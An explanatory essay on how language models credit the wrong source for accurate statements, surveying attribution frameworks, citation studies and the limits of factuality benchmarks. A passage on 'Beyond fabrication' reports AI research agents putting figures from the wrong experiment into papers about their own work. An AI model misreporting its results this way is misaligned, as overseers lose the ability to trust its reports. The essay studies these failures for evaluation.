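# When a language model gets the content right but credits the wrong source

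## Right content, wrong source: what the failure is

Language models often name a source for their statements, as a link, a numbered citation, a marked region of a page, or the name of an author, speaker or publisher. Misattribution occurs when the statement is accurate but the model credits the wrong source. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI research tool whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The tool correctly answers that it does, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), a Supreme Court case about the warnings police must give before they question a suspect in custody. *Miranda* contains nothing on marriage. *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) settled the matter. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, uses this made-up answer to illustrate its grading scheme.

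The answer makes one claim about the law, that the Constitution protects the right, and one about a document, that *Miranda* supports that statement. Both are claims of fact, and anyone can open the case and see that the second is false. So when researchers treat misattribution as separate from factual error, by "factual error" they can only mean error about the content, which is what a statement says about the world apart from the source it credits. The part of the answer that credits a source is the attribution.

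A lawyer who takes the answer on trust still gets the law right, but anyone who checks it is sent to the wrong page and has to search again or discard a sound answer. Manos Koukoumidis, chief executive of the AI company Oumi, asked in The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" *Hallucination-Free?* describes such errors as potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are harder to spot, since the lawyer has to open the citation, read it, weigh its authority and compare it with the statement.

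### The four outcomes

Content and attribution can each be right or wrong. In the table below, the top row uses the answers from *Hallucination-Free?*, and the bottom row uses two cases from The Star's article.

| | Attribution right | Attribution wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Content right** | The Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | **Misattribution:** the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* |
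| **Content wrong** | Thomas Germain is the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing the hoax blog post that makes this claim | There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, citing the Hall's website, which lists Ma |

"Right" in the attribution columns means a reader could confirm the statement from the source. Stricter tests exist, such as whether the model relied on that source or whether the source was the first to report the finding.

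The hot-dog case involves a false claim copied accurately from its source. Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a post about an invented South Dakota championship and ranked himself first. A day later, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, repeated the ranking. An answer that links to the post for this claim attributes it correctly. The error is trusting the post, and changing the citation wouldn't fix that.

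In the Yo-Yo Ma case, the model links to the page that settles the question but misreports what the page says. This is an attribution error as well as a content error, even though the page is the right one. A grader has to check the source against the model's statement, and here the page contradicts it.

Real misattributions are rarely as glaring as the *Miranda* citation. Several come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded AI assistants' answers to news questions. In one case, ChatGPT quoted a description of Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States as "balanced and fair" but attributed the words to President Volodymyr Zelensky. The speaker was Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's minister for economic affairs, and the article ChatGPT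 linked to credits her correctly. An answer can credit a speaker, a publisher and a web page at once, and any one of them can be wrong while the others are right. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a test of models that check citations, lists 19 kinds of planted error, with separate entries for crediting the wrong person or organization and for linking to a real page on the wrong topic.

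### Where misattribution ends

If an answer affirms the right to same-sex marriage but cites no case, the lawyer still has to find one. *Hallucination-Free?* classifies such an answer as incomplete rather than as a hallucination, because it makes no false claim about any source.

Incomplete citation is a related but subtler failure. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One supplied document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both to confirm the answer. If the model cites only the coup report, the citation is correct but the evidence is incomplete. If it cites the coup report and an unrelated document, the evidence is still incomplete and one of the sources is wrong.

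*A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements that help to sort these cases. References should fully back every statement, and every reference should directly support the statement it accompanies. Missing and partial citations break the first requirement, and misattribution breaks the second. A test that measures only how much of the needed evidence a model cites can miss misattribution.

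Misattribution is harder to separate from plain distortion. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of AI search, notes that an answer may drop a crucial qualifier from its source, reverse the direction of a claim, or attach the claim to a passage that changes its meaning. One answer in the EBU and BBC study said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but according to the broadcaster that checked it, the source suggested a lack of "preparation". If the altered statement happens to be true, the answer is a misattribution, because the cited page does not support it. If the alteration made the statement false, the content is wrong too. A grader limited to "supported" and "unsupported" has to put such cases in one category or the other. *Verified Misguidance* instead uses a five-level scale and counts scores of 2 or lower as failures. This makes the cut-off explicit, but someone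 still has to choose where to set it.

A wrong source can also be real or invented. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the EBU and BBC's graders plausible links to pages that did not exist. When the content is true, citing an invented source and citing a real but irrelevant one are both misattribution, because neither source supports the statement. The two need separate counts because different checks catch them. A lookup can establish whether a link or a case number exists, but checking whether a document supports the statement requires reading it.

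*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, runs the two checks in that order. For all but one model, nearly all the citations led to real papers. Of 4,649 real citations, 11% to 16% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, depending on which of two models did the grading. The audit graded only support, so the claims themselves could be true or false. A count of invented sources would have missed all of these citations. *Hallucination-Free?* makes the same point with an extreme example, a tool that links to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query and so never invents a case. Invented sources also do a harm of their own. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that dead links to its site on polarizing topics would lead readers to think it had quietly removed articles.

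### Claims, benchmarks, memory, retrieval and judges

An answer usually contains several claims, meaning single assertions that someone can check, so one answer can occupy more than one cell of the table. In late May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Pope Francis was the current leader of the Catholic Church, though he had died in April, and cited a page on Yle's website. The next sentence correctly said that he was elected in March 2013 and was the first pope from Latin America, but it cited the Wikipedia article about Yle. The first sentence has the content wrong and the second is a misattribution, so a single grade for the whole answer would hide the difference. Oumi's analysis of AI Overviews found 4,876 claims in 1,609 answers, about three per answer (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*).

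A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with known answers, that researchers use to compare models. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of just over 4,000 hard factual questions.

How likely a model is to credit the wrong source depends on how it produces its answer. A model that answers from memory, which some papers call "closed-book", uses what it learned in training and has no documents to consult. If asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* and a source, it generates both by the same process. In the "open-book" arrangement, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component first finds relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. The model can then copy a citation from real material, but it can still attach the wrong document to a statement, or ignore the documents and answer from memory. Li and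 colleagues describe a further arrangement in which the system writes its answer first and then searches for pages to cite. A page found that way may support the statement without having played any part in producing it.

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Oumi's set-up shows why content and attribution need to be judged differently. To judge correctness, GPT-5 compared each AI Overview with the known answer to the question, which doesn't require the citations. To judge support, Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, compared each claim with the text of the cited pages, which can be done without knowing whether the claim is true. Judges also make mistakes, so Oumi's staff checked a sample by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, they found no false positives from the support judge and a false-negative rate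 of about 3%, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

### How the failure got its names

Before 2021, researchers studying machine-written summaries and dialogue used the terms "hallucination" and "faithfulness" loosely when discussing text that strayed from its sources, and each group measured it differently. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a common standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s*, made at time *t*, is attributable to the passages *P* that the system offers for it if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

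Their running example is a dialogue about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the system says Harrison was 25 when it was released. The passage need not state his age, because a reader can calculate it from the birth date (February 1943) and release date (November 1968) given there. The reader also has to work out what the short reply "he was 25 years old" means in context before checking it against the passage.

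Whether an attribution passes can depend on the time *t*. Copilot stated that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. If a grader checks only whether the article mentions such a trial under way, the attribution may pass, and the fault is that the content is out of date. If the grader reads the sentence as a statement about 2025, as the AIS definition requires, a 2006 article cannot support it, so the attribution fails too.

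Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out whether a statement is true, so AIS sorts answers by the table's columns and not by its rows. A statement that fails AIS may be true or false, and the framework has no separate term for statements that fail but are true.

Legal research has a similar category, the "misgrounded" answer. *Hallucination-Free?* first grades an answer for correctness, then classifies correct answers as "grounded", "misgrounded" or "ungrounded". A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not apply or that the answer misinterprets. This is nearly the same as misattribution, except that in law the source must also be good authority. An answer that accurately reports a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction can pass the AIS test and still count as misgrounded. The study defines a hallucination as any answer that is either incorrect or misgrounded, so its headline rates combine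 two kinds of failure.

That definition was partly a reply to the industry. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, another for plausible but false responses. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true at most in the sense that the links lead to real documents. "Ungrounded" has also changed meaning. *Hallucination-Free?* uses it for a correct answer without citations for its key statements. The Star's article uses it for an answer whose linked pages do not completely support it, which includes much of what the legal study calls misgrounded.

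Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) made a different distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. If a model answers from memory and then finds a page that supports the answer, its citation is correct but unfaithful. A reader can still confirm the statement from that page, so this is not misattribution by the ordinary test of whether the source supports the statement.

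Buchmann and Gurevych introduced "citation failure" for a valid response with incomplete evidence, and "response failure" for a response that is itself flawed. Citation failure is broader than misattribution because it includes the answer about Kinshasa that cites one good document but omits the other. They consider a response valid if some combination of the supplied documents supports it, whether or not it is true in the real world. Some of their test documents are about fictional entities, so that a model cannot answer from memory.

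In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) coined the term "attribution hallucination" for when a model answers a question about a long PDF correctly but marks the wrong region as evidence. Citing the right document but the wrong table counts as a failure, although a test that checked only the document would pass it.

The most recent use of the word is the loosest. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers that AI research agents wrote about their own experiments. Of 53 numbers that the record did not support, only 6 had no match in the agent's files. The other 47 were real values from those files that belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and the paper's subtitle calls such values "misattributed numbers". The finding is useful because people may assume that an unsupported number was invented. But a sentence that reports one experiment's score as another's is false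 about the world, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table.

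## Deciding which source counts as the right one

Suppose a national statistics agency announces that unemployment was 4.2% in March. A newspaper reports the figure, and a news aggregator republishes the article word for word. A user then asks an AI search tool for the rate. The tool retrieves the copy, and the model reads it, answers "4.2%" and cites the agency's announcement, which it never opened.

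Whether that citation is right depends on its purpose. A reader can confirm the figure from the announcement, which is its original source and among the most authoritative on unemployment. But the model didn't use the announcement. An evaluator can therefore test a citation in four ways: whether the source supports the statement, whether the model relied on the source, whether the statement originated there, and whether the source is a suitable authority on the question.

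### Support

Under the AIS test of Rashkin and colleagues, a source supports a statement if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [statement]." The system has to supply the source along with the statement, so a bad citation still fails if the grader later finds a good page. The system may also supply several passages, which the grader reads together. In one of their examples, the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* film trilogy runs for 558 minutes, and the evidence gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader has to add these up, know that the three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Readers differ in what they know, so grading instructions should specify how much background knowledge to allow.

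Evaluators should say how closely a source must match the model's statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes three tests for a match. Suppose a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. An exact-match test accepts only a source that contains "3,475 kilometers". A paraphrase test also accepts "3,475,000 meters". An entailment test, which asks whether the statement follows logically from the source, would accept a page that gives only the radius. Exact matching is the easiest to automate, but it can be too lenient as well as too strict, since it would accept a page about a road 3,475 kilometers long.

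If a citation fails the support test, the reader pays, because the page doesn't let them check the answer.

### Reliance

A model relied on a source if that source led it to make the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025; earlier version 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those the system retrieved for the model, it must support the claim, and it must have had a causal effect on it.

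In one example, a model has to name the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife document is wrong. Citing the other one is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from that document and not from memory. The output is the same either way, so a grader can't tell from reading it where the answer came from. A model may also cite a document that influenced its answer but doesn't contain the statement.

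Testing whether a model relied on a cited document therefore means changing the input, and Wallat and colleagues propose two ways to do this. If someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should too. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a citation that meets both may still be unfaithful.

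Worledge and colleagues use two terms to separate support from reliance. *Corroborative* attribution links a statement to a source whose content backs it up. The same sources would corroborate the statement whichever model wrote it. *Contributive* attribution links a statement to a source that influenced the model that produced it. They restrict this term to training data and define it by what would change if the model had trained without that source. One measure is the change in the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the original answer. They also propose checking whether the retrained model's answer differs in meaning from the original. For example, the missing source contributed if the retrained model says the Moon's diameter is "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it says "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original answer.

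Retraining a large model once for every source is impractical, so researchers have to estimate these effects. Contribution is easier to measure for supplied documents, because an experimenter can delete a passage from the model's input and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Buchmann and Gurevych use the term for supplied documents.

An auditor who mistakes a source that supports the answer for the one the model relied on may wrongly conclude that the model used its documents, when the answer came from its training. The auditor may not notice the mistake until a document changes and the answer doesn't.

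### Origination

The originating source is the person or publication that first made the statement or finding. Two pages with identical text can get different results under this test, so the grader needs to know which came first and whether one drew on the other.

A wrong source here deprives the author or publisher of credit. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023), a position paper arguing that language models should cite their sources, lists both verification and credit to authors as benefits of citations. Credit for originating a finding also differs from credit for contributing to a model. If a model learned of a discovery only from an encyclopedia article, the discoverer originated the finding, but the encyclopedia's text contributed to the output. Anyone designing a scheme to pay authors has to decide whether to pay the discoverer or the encyclopedia's author.

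### Authority

A source is a fit authority if people in the field would accept that kind of source as settling the question. A personal blog may be enough for a cooking question but not for a medical one. *Verified Misguidance* scores fitness separately from support, based on the combination of subject area and publication type. The hoax post about hot-dog eating supports the claim it is cited for, but it is not a fit authority.

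A citation that fails this test makes a claim seem more authoritative than it is. A link to a wellness blog under a medical answer looks much like a link to a health agency. The damage is worse if the model takes a claim from the blog and credits the agency, because even a reader who checks the source's name will be misled.

### The unemployment figure under all four tests

The model in the opening example could have cited any of three pages.

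| Page cited | Supports the figure | Model relied on it | Originated the figure | Fit authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's announcement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newspaper's article | Yes | No | No | For a casual question |
| Aggregator's copy | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No single page passes every test. Under the first condition set by Wallat and colleagues, the model did not rely on the agency's announcement, because the system did not retrieve it. This holds even though there would have been no article to copy without the announcement.

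The agency's announcement passes the support test partly by luck. If the newspaper had misprinted the rate as 4.3%, the model would have repeated the error and cited an announcement that contradicts it. A more candid answer would name the agency as the origin of the figure and link to the copy as where the model found it. A grader could then apply the origination test to the name and the support and reliance tests to the link.

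### Hard cases

Newspapers often license their articles to other outlets, so the same text can appear on dozens of sites. Every complete copy passes the support test, but only the original passes the origination test. Reliance is harder to establish. If a model receives two copies of an article, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, and an experimenter who removes one document at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The experimenter has to remove all the copies together. Copies can also come to differ, for instance when the newspaper corrects its article and another outlet doesn't update its copy.

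A similar problem arises when a model cites a secondary source for a primary finding, such as a review article for the result of a drug trial. The review supports the statement that the trial found a benefit, but it didn't originate the finding. Worledge and colleagues handle such cases with a "relevance function", which ranks sources that have already passed the main test. They note that primary sources tend to be more relevant than secondary ones for written reports. A grader could therefore give the review less credit than the trial without marking it wrong. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents an interface that lets readers expand the citations inside a quoted excerpt to reach the evidence behind it. But if the answer says that the *review* found the benefit, the attribution is false, and a grader can confirm this by reading the review.

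Two of the tests don't work for common knowledge. It makes little sense to ask who first stated that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and so many training documents contain this fact that removing one would probably change nothing. Worledge and colleagues doubt that a single source's influence on a large model is noticeable even for less familiar facts. The support test still works, though a great many pages would pass it. Writers usually leave such facts uncited, but Buchmann and Gurevych require models to cite the relevant supplied document even for facts the model could state without it, because readers still need a way to check them. This requirement is reasonable when the documents are at hand.

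The opposite fault is to cite what needs no citation. Wallat and colleagues describe a user asking how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The answer had five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months", which was all the user had asked for. An average score over all the citations would give credit for the five easy ones. Before looking at the citations, graders should decide which statements need a source.

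Often several sources are equally good. If the answer key lists only one, graders will mark sound citations as wrong, so the key should contain a set of sources or a rule for which ones to accept. How many the model must cite depends on the purpose. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a few corroborating sources may be enough for an ordinary question, whereas a claim about how well a drug works might need every relevant study. A complete list is also needed to compensate authors, since anyone left out goes unpaid. Graders should count ten articles based on one agency's announcement of the unemployment rate as one piece of evidence, because they all get the figure from the same place.

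When a source supports only part of a statement, as in the Kinshasa example, graders need to ask two questions in order. The first is whether the cited sources together support the whole statement. If they don't, the second is whether each source supports some part of it. A source is wrong only if the answer to the second question is no. Worledge and colleagues allow graders to split a sentence into clauses and check each against its own source, which shows more precisely which part lacks support. Splitting doesn't help when the statement is a total or a comparison, because the sources only support it jointly.

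Finally, a page may change after the model cites it. The AIS test attaches a time to the statement, but the source needs a date too. The live page is useful for showing what a reader would find now, but a grader can fairly call the citation wrong only by checking a copy saved when the model answered. Without that copy, the grader should record the citation as impossible to check.

### Do readers open citations?

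Few readers open citations, so a wrong one sends few people to the wrong page. A skeptic might therefore say that crediting the wrong source doesn't matter when the content is right, because the reader still comes away with a true belief.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The study could have missed some clicks on citations, because it counted only the first three sources in each overview and collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed, but even a rate several times higher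 would be low.

Perhaps people searching Google mostly want quick answers and would check more carefully if accuracy mattered to them. The evidence is thin. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with the help of a chatbot that showed each of them about 26 citations. When the interface hid the source text behind badges, they clicked on badges an average of about four times. So people open some sources when their task calls for them, but leave most unopened.

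### Do irrelevant citations raise trust?

Even if readers seldom open citations, seeing one may still affect them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 participants, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer came with no citations, one or five. The citations were web pages that Google returned for the text of the answer or, in other groups, pages taken at random from other participants' questions.

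Citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), where checking meant hovering over a number to see the web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

The evidence that citations raised trust even when they were random is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The two estimates imply a net gain of only about 0.13 points for random citations, and the paper's direct comparison covers only the answers that participants checked. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which probably makes the effects look more certain than they are.

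A larger experiment points the same way. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-generated answers to nine set queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw answers with clickable references, and others saw the same text without them. The references raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, a small but statistically clear effect. Among participants who saw references, answers that included a broken, invalid or invented one were trusted about as much as answers with only the original references, with no detectable difference (an estimated change of −0.02 points).

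Li and Aral conclude that even invalid references create trust. But they replaced only one reference in each of seven of the nine answers, and left the other two answers alone because Google's references there were already invented. A participant could easily have missed the change, or relied on the references that were still valid. The result shows that readers don't penalize one bad reference among several, but it doesn't show that they would accept an answer whose references are all irrelevant.

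Neither experiment tests the most common kind of misattribution, a real page on the right topic that doesn't support the statement. Ding and colleagues' random pages came from other people's questions, so readers could often spot them from the web address alone. A page on the right topic is harder to catch, and I expect it would reduce trust less.

Showing readers more of the evidence may not be enough to change what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that matched each claim in an AI answer to claims and evidence in the source papers, and flagged unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on the model just as much when editing text it had written.

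### When a wrong source is harmless

These findings partly support the skeptic. Someone who wants a quick fact, gets the right one and never looks at the citation loses nothing if the source is wrong, and neither does a reader who already knows the answer.

But the skeptic, like a grader with an answer key, already knows the content is right. The reader doesn't, and sees the same kind of link under true and false answers. If unsupported citations raise trust about as much as good ones, they also raise trust in false answers, and the reader's only protection is to open the cited page. The people who do so tend to have the most at stake. Some of them also need the source itself. A lawyer, for example, can't file a brief that cites *Miranda* for a right to marry, even if the point of law is correct.

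An auditor needs to know which sources a model used, even when the content is correct. Worledge and colleagues imagine a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer wants to know that the contract complies with local law and that the model hasn't borrowed from contracts written for other states. A citation to the local statute addresses only the first concern. But for someone who only wants to confirm a statement, an unfaithful citation, meaning one to a page the model didn't rely on, is harmless as long as the page supports the statement.

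Crediting the wrong source harms the original's authors and publishers whether or not the reader gets a true answer. If anything, an accurate answer is worse for them, because it gives the reader less reason to visit the original. They probably lose few visitors to a wrong link when only 1% of visits lead to a click, but they still lose recognition, and they would lose money too if payments were tied to citations. Some originators have little to lose, such as a statistics agency that may not mind if people learn the unemployment rate from a newspaper.

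Crediting the wrong source can also give a true statement too much authority. If a model credits a health agency with a result from one small study, the result may turn out to be right, but the credit gives the reader a false reason to act on it now. If the model instead credits a true and uncontroversial statement to a less authoritative source than it could have, the harm is slight.

### Choosing a test

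The rule that follows is to ask who will use the citation and what they will do with it, and then apply the test that this use requires:

- To find out whether readers can confirm answers, test support. This is the sensible default.
- To find out how a model produced its answer, test reliance by changing or removing documents. Reading the citations won't reveal it.
- To assign credit, test origination. If the aim is to pay for the use of training data, test contribution instead.
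- To judge advice in fields such as medicine or law, require both support and authority.

An evaluation with more than one purpose should report a separate result for each test, because a citation like the one to the statistics agency can pass three tests and fail the fourth. Before grading starts, the evaluator should also decide which copies count as the same source, how many sources a statement needs, and which dated version of each page to use.

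## Why a factuality score does not show the failure

A factuality test measures whether a model's statements are true. Most such tests ignore the source an answer cites, because the grader compares the answer with a separate reference, such as a short answer key or an encyclopedia. A wrong citation can therefore go unnoticed.

### Short answers against a key

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI built SimpleQA. One trainer wrote a question with a single indisputable answer and linked to a page that supported the answer. A second trainer answered independently, and the question stayed in the benchmark only if their answers matched. The trainers' sources for each of the 4,326 questions had to come from at least two websites.

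The grader is a language model that receives only the question, the answer key and the model's response, so it has no source to check the response against. It marks the response correct if the response contains the key and doesn't contradict it. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the key is Michio Sugeno. If a model replied, "Michio Sugeno, according to the Nobel Prize website," the grader would mark it correct because the name matches and the key mentions no website.

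This kind of grading has the same limit when people answer the questions. As a quality check, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of them, and six of the errors were answers that contradicted the page the trainer had cited. These counted as errors because the answers were wrong, so a right answer with an irrelevant citation would have counted as correct.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the benchmark, cuts it to 1,000 cleaner questions and tells the grader that "only the direct answer matters". The grader should ignore anything else unless it contradicts the answer key. That is sensible in a test of knowledge, since long answers had confused the old grader, but it means the grader ignores citations too.

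They also gave many numerical keys an acceptable range. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and its key is 2,111,578, with a margin of about 5%. A model answered 2,111,532 and credited the figure to the Association of Leading Visitor Attractions. The old grader marked this wrong, but the new one marks it right. The difference of 46 visitors hardly matters as a fact about the castle, but if the key is the association's own figure, the answer credits the association with a number it didn't publish.

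*Thomson* (2026), an August report on continual learning in frontier models, still describes SimpleQA Verified as a test taken without tools and graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. Models that can search score almost perfectly on it, so it is useful only for testing memory.

Even when a model can search the web, a factuality test may not check its sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of four tests. One of them, FACTS Search, has 1,884 questions for models with web search, but its grader receives only the question, the response and the answer key. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 83.8%, but that figure doesn't show how often the pages the model found supported its answers.

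Another test in the suite, FACTS Grounding v2, does compare each response with a supplied document. OpenAI's o3, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored between 73% and 76% on Search, but 36%, 55% and 62% respectively on Grounding. These results show that a model's score against an answer key is a poor guide to how closely it keeps to a source, although the tasks are too different for the gap between the scores to measure misattribution. The headline FACTS Score averages all four tests, so it doesn't show this gap.

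### Claims against a reference text

Longer answers need a different procedure. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each), and checked every relevant fact against English Wikipedia. For a response *y* with a set of facts *A* and a reference text *C*, the score is

f(y) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of facts in *A*)

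A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. *C* is the same for every system, and the formula does not include the page that a system cites. According to Wikipedia, the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2020. A system that states this but cites a page about a different fighter still gets full credit.

Conversely, annotators may mark a true fact in a biography as unsupported because Wikipedia omits it, even though the cited page confirms it. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors from the search-based system PerplexityAI. Seven were claims they rejected after reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have mentioned if true.

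PerplexityAI scored 71.5% on FActScore, against 58.3% for ChatGPT. PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation was almost no indication of whether a sentence was accurate. These percentages count citations of any quality, so they don't show how many were wrong. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, also splits the text and checks it against a reference.

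### Final answers about documents

DocVQA and similar benchmarks consist of questions about scanned or PDF documents, and most score only the final answer. Suppose the question is what a company's revenue was in 2023, and the figure appears in a table on page 12 of its annual report. A model gives the right figure but cites a table on page 30 that covers a different year. The answer passes because the figure matches the answer key. It would also pass if the model had remembered the figure from training and never used the report.

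Some newer benchmarks do mark the evidence. Ma and colleagues mention ViDoRe V3, in which annotators drew boxes around the relevant parts of each page. The annotators often disagreed about where to draw them, and their agreement was only 0.50, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. CiteVQA, Ma and colleagues' own benchmark, uses software to standardize the regions, and its main score gives credit only when both the answer and the region are right.

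*ResearchQA* (2026), which tests answers about scientific papers, grades factual accuracy and citations separately. One of its citation scores is the share of quoted passages that appear in the paper. This catches invented quotations but not real but irrelevant ones, so another score checks whether each citation matches a passage that the answer key accepts. *SourceBench* (2026) rates the quality of the cited pages themselves, including how recent they are and whether they give evidence for their claims. Some current tests therefore grade sources, but a model can still score high on the best-known factuality tests no matter what it cites.

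### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and cite one source per answer. Both get 90 answers right. System A credits the wrong source in 5 of those 90, and System B in 55.

| Out of 100 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right content, right source | 85 | 35 |
| Right content, wrong source | 5 | 55 |
| Wrong content | 10 | 10 |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** |

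When System B answers correctly, the source it credits is wrong about six times in ten. For System A, the source is wrong about once in 18 correct answers.

SimpleQA's other main measure, the F-score, doesn't distinguish the systems either. Wei and colleagues calculate it as 2*c* ÷ (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*), where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted. Both systems have *c* = 90, *i* = 10 and *n* = 0, so both score 0.9. Changing every citation wouldn't change any of these counts. Adding more questions wouldn't help, because the grader doesn't record the difference in citations. This is why Oumi's study of AI Overviews needed a second judge for the citations.

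### The opposite blind spot

A test can also go wrong if it checks only whether each source supports its sentence, because a false claim copied faithfully from an unreliable page will pass. For example, an answer that repeats the hot-dog hoax and cites the hoax post gets full marks.

Min and colleagues found a less obvious case, in which PerplexityAI repeated a false claim from Wikipedia that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. Wikipedia's own table listed only one. A judge that compared the claim with the Wikipedia sentence would pass it, but Min and colleagues' annotators marked it as an error.

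A score's name doesn't always show what kind of test it is. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that explores a subject and writes reports, has a "factuality" score that measures whether the cited sources support each claim. The judge receives only the claim and the text of those sources. If a claim has several citations, *Nomad* uses the highest score among them, so a claim can score well even if only one of its citations supports it.

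Such a judge should still not use outside knowledge, because it might then pass a true claim that the cited page doesn't mention, which is the error a support test should catch. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which presents a training method for research agents, instructs its citation checker to use only the supplied sources and not to judge their authority. The method grades the final report separately for factual and logical quality. Rewarding an agent only for supported citations would not train it to prefer reliable pages to unreliable ones.

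### When the source is the question

A factuality test does catch misattribution when the question asks for the source. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to tempt models into repeating popular misconceptions. Graders compare each response with true and false reference answers. One category has 16 questions about misquotations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to make models more truthful by adjusting their internal activity, prints all 16 with sample answers.

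Seven of the 16 questions ask who said or wrote certain words. Before the adjustment, the model got five of them wrong. It credited Plato with George Santayana's line "Only the dead have seen the end of war" and the Dalai Lama with a sentence from Michael Cunningham's novel *The Hours*. The graders could catch these errors because the answer key contains the author's name. Most of the other nine questions ask what a named person or character said, so they can show when the model credits a real speaker with false words.

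Even on TruthfulQA, an answer can pass without naming the right source. The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it avoids saying anything false, so "I have no comment" passes. When asked who actually said "Let them eat cake", the model replied that Marie Antoinette never did. This counted as true, though it didn't mention Rousseau, who reported the remark and is the source the answer key lists.

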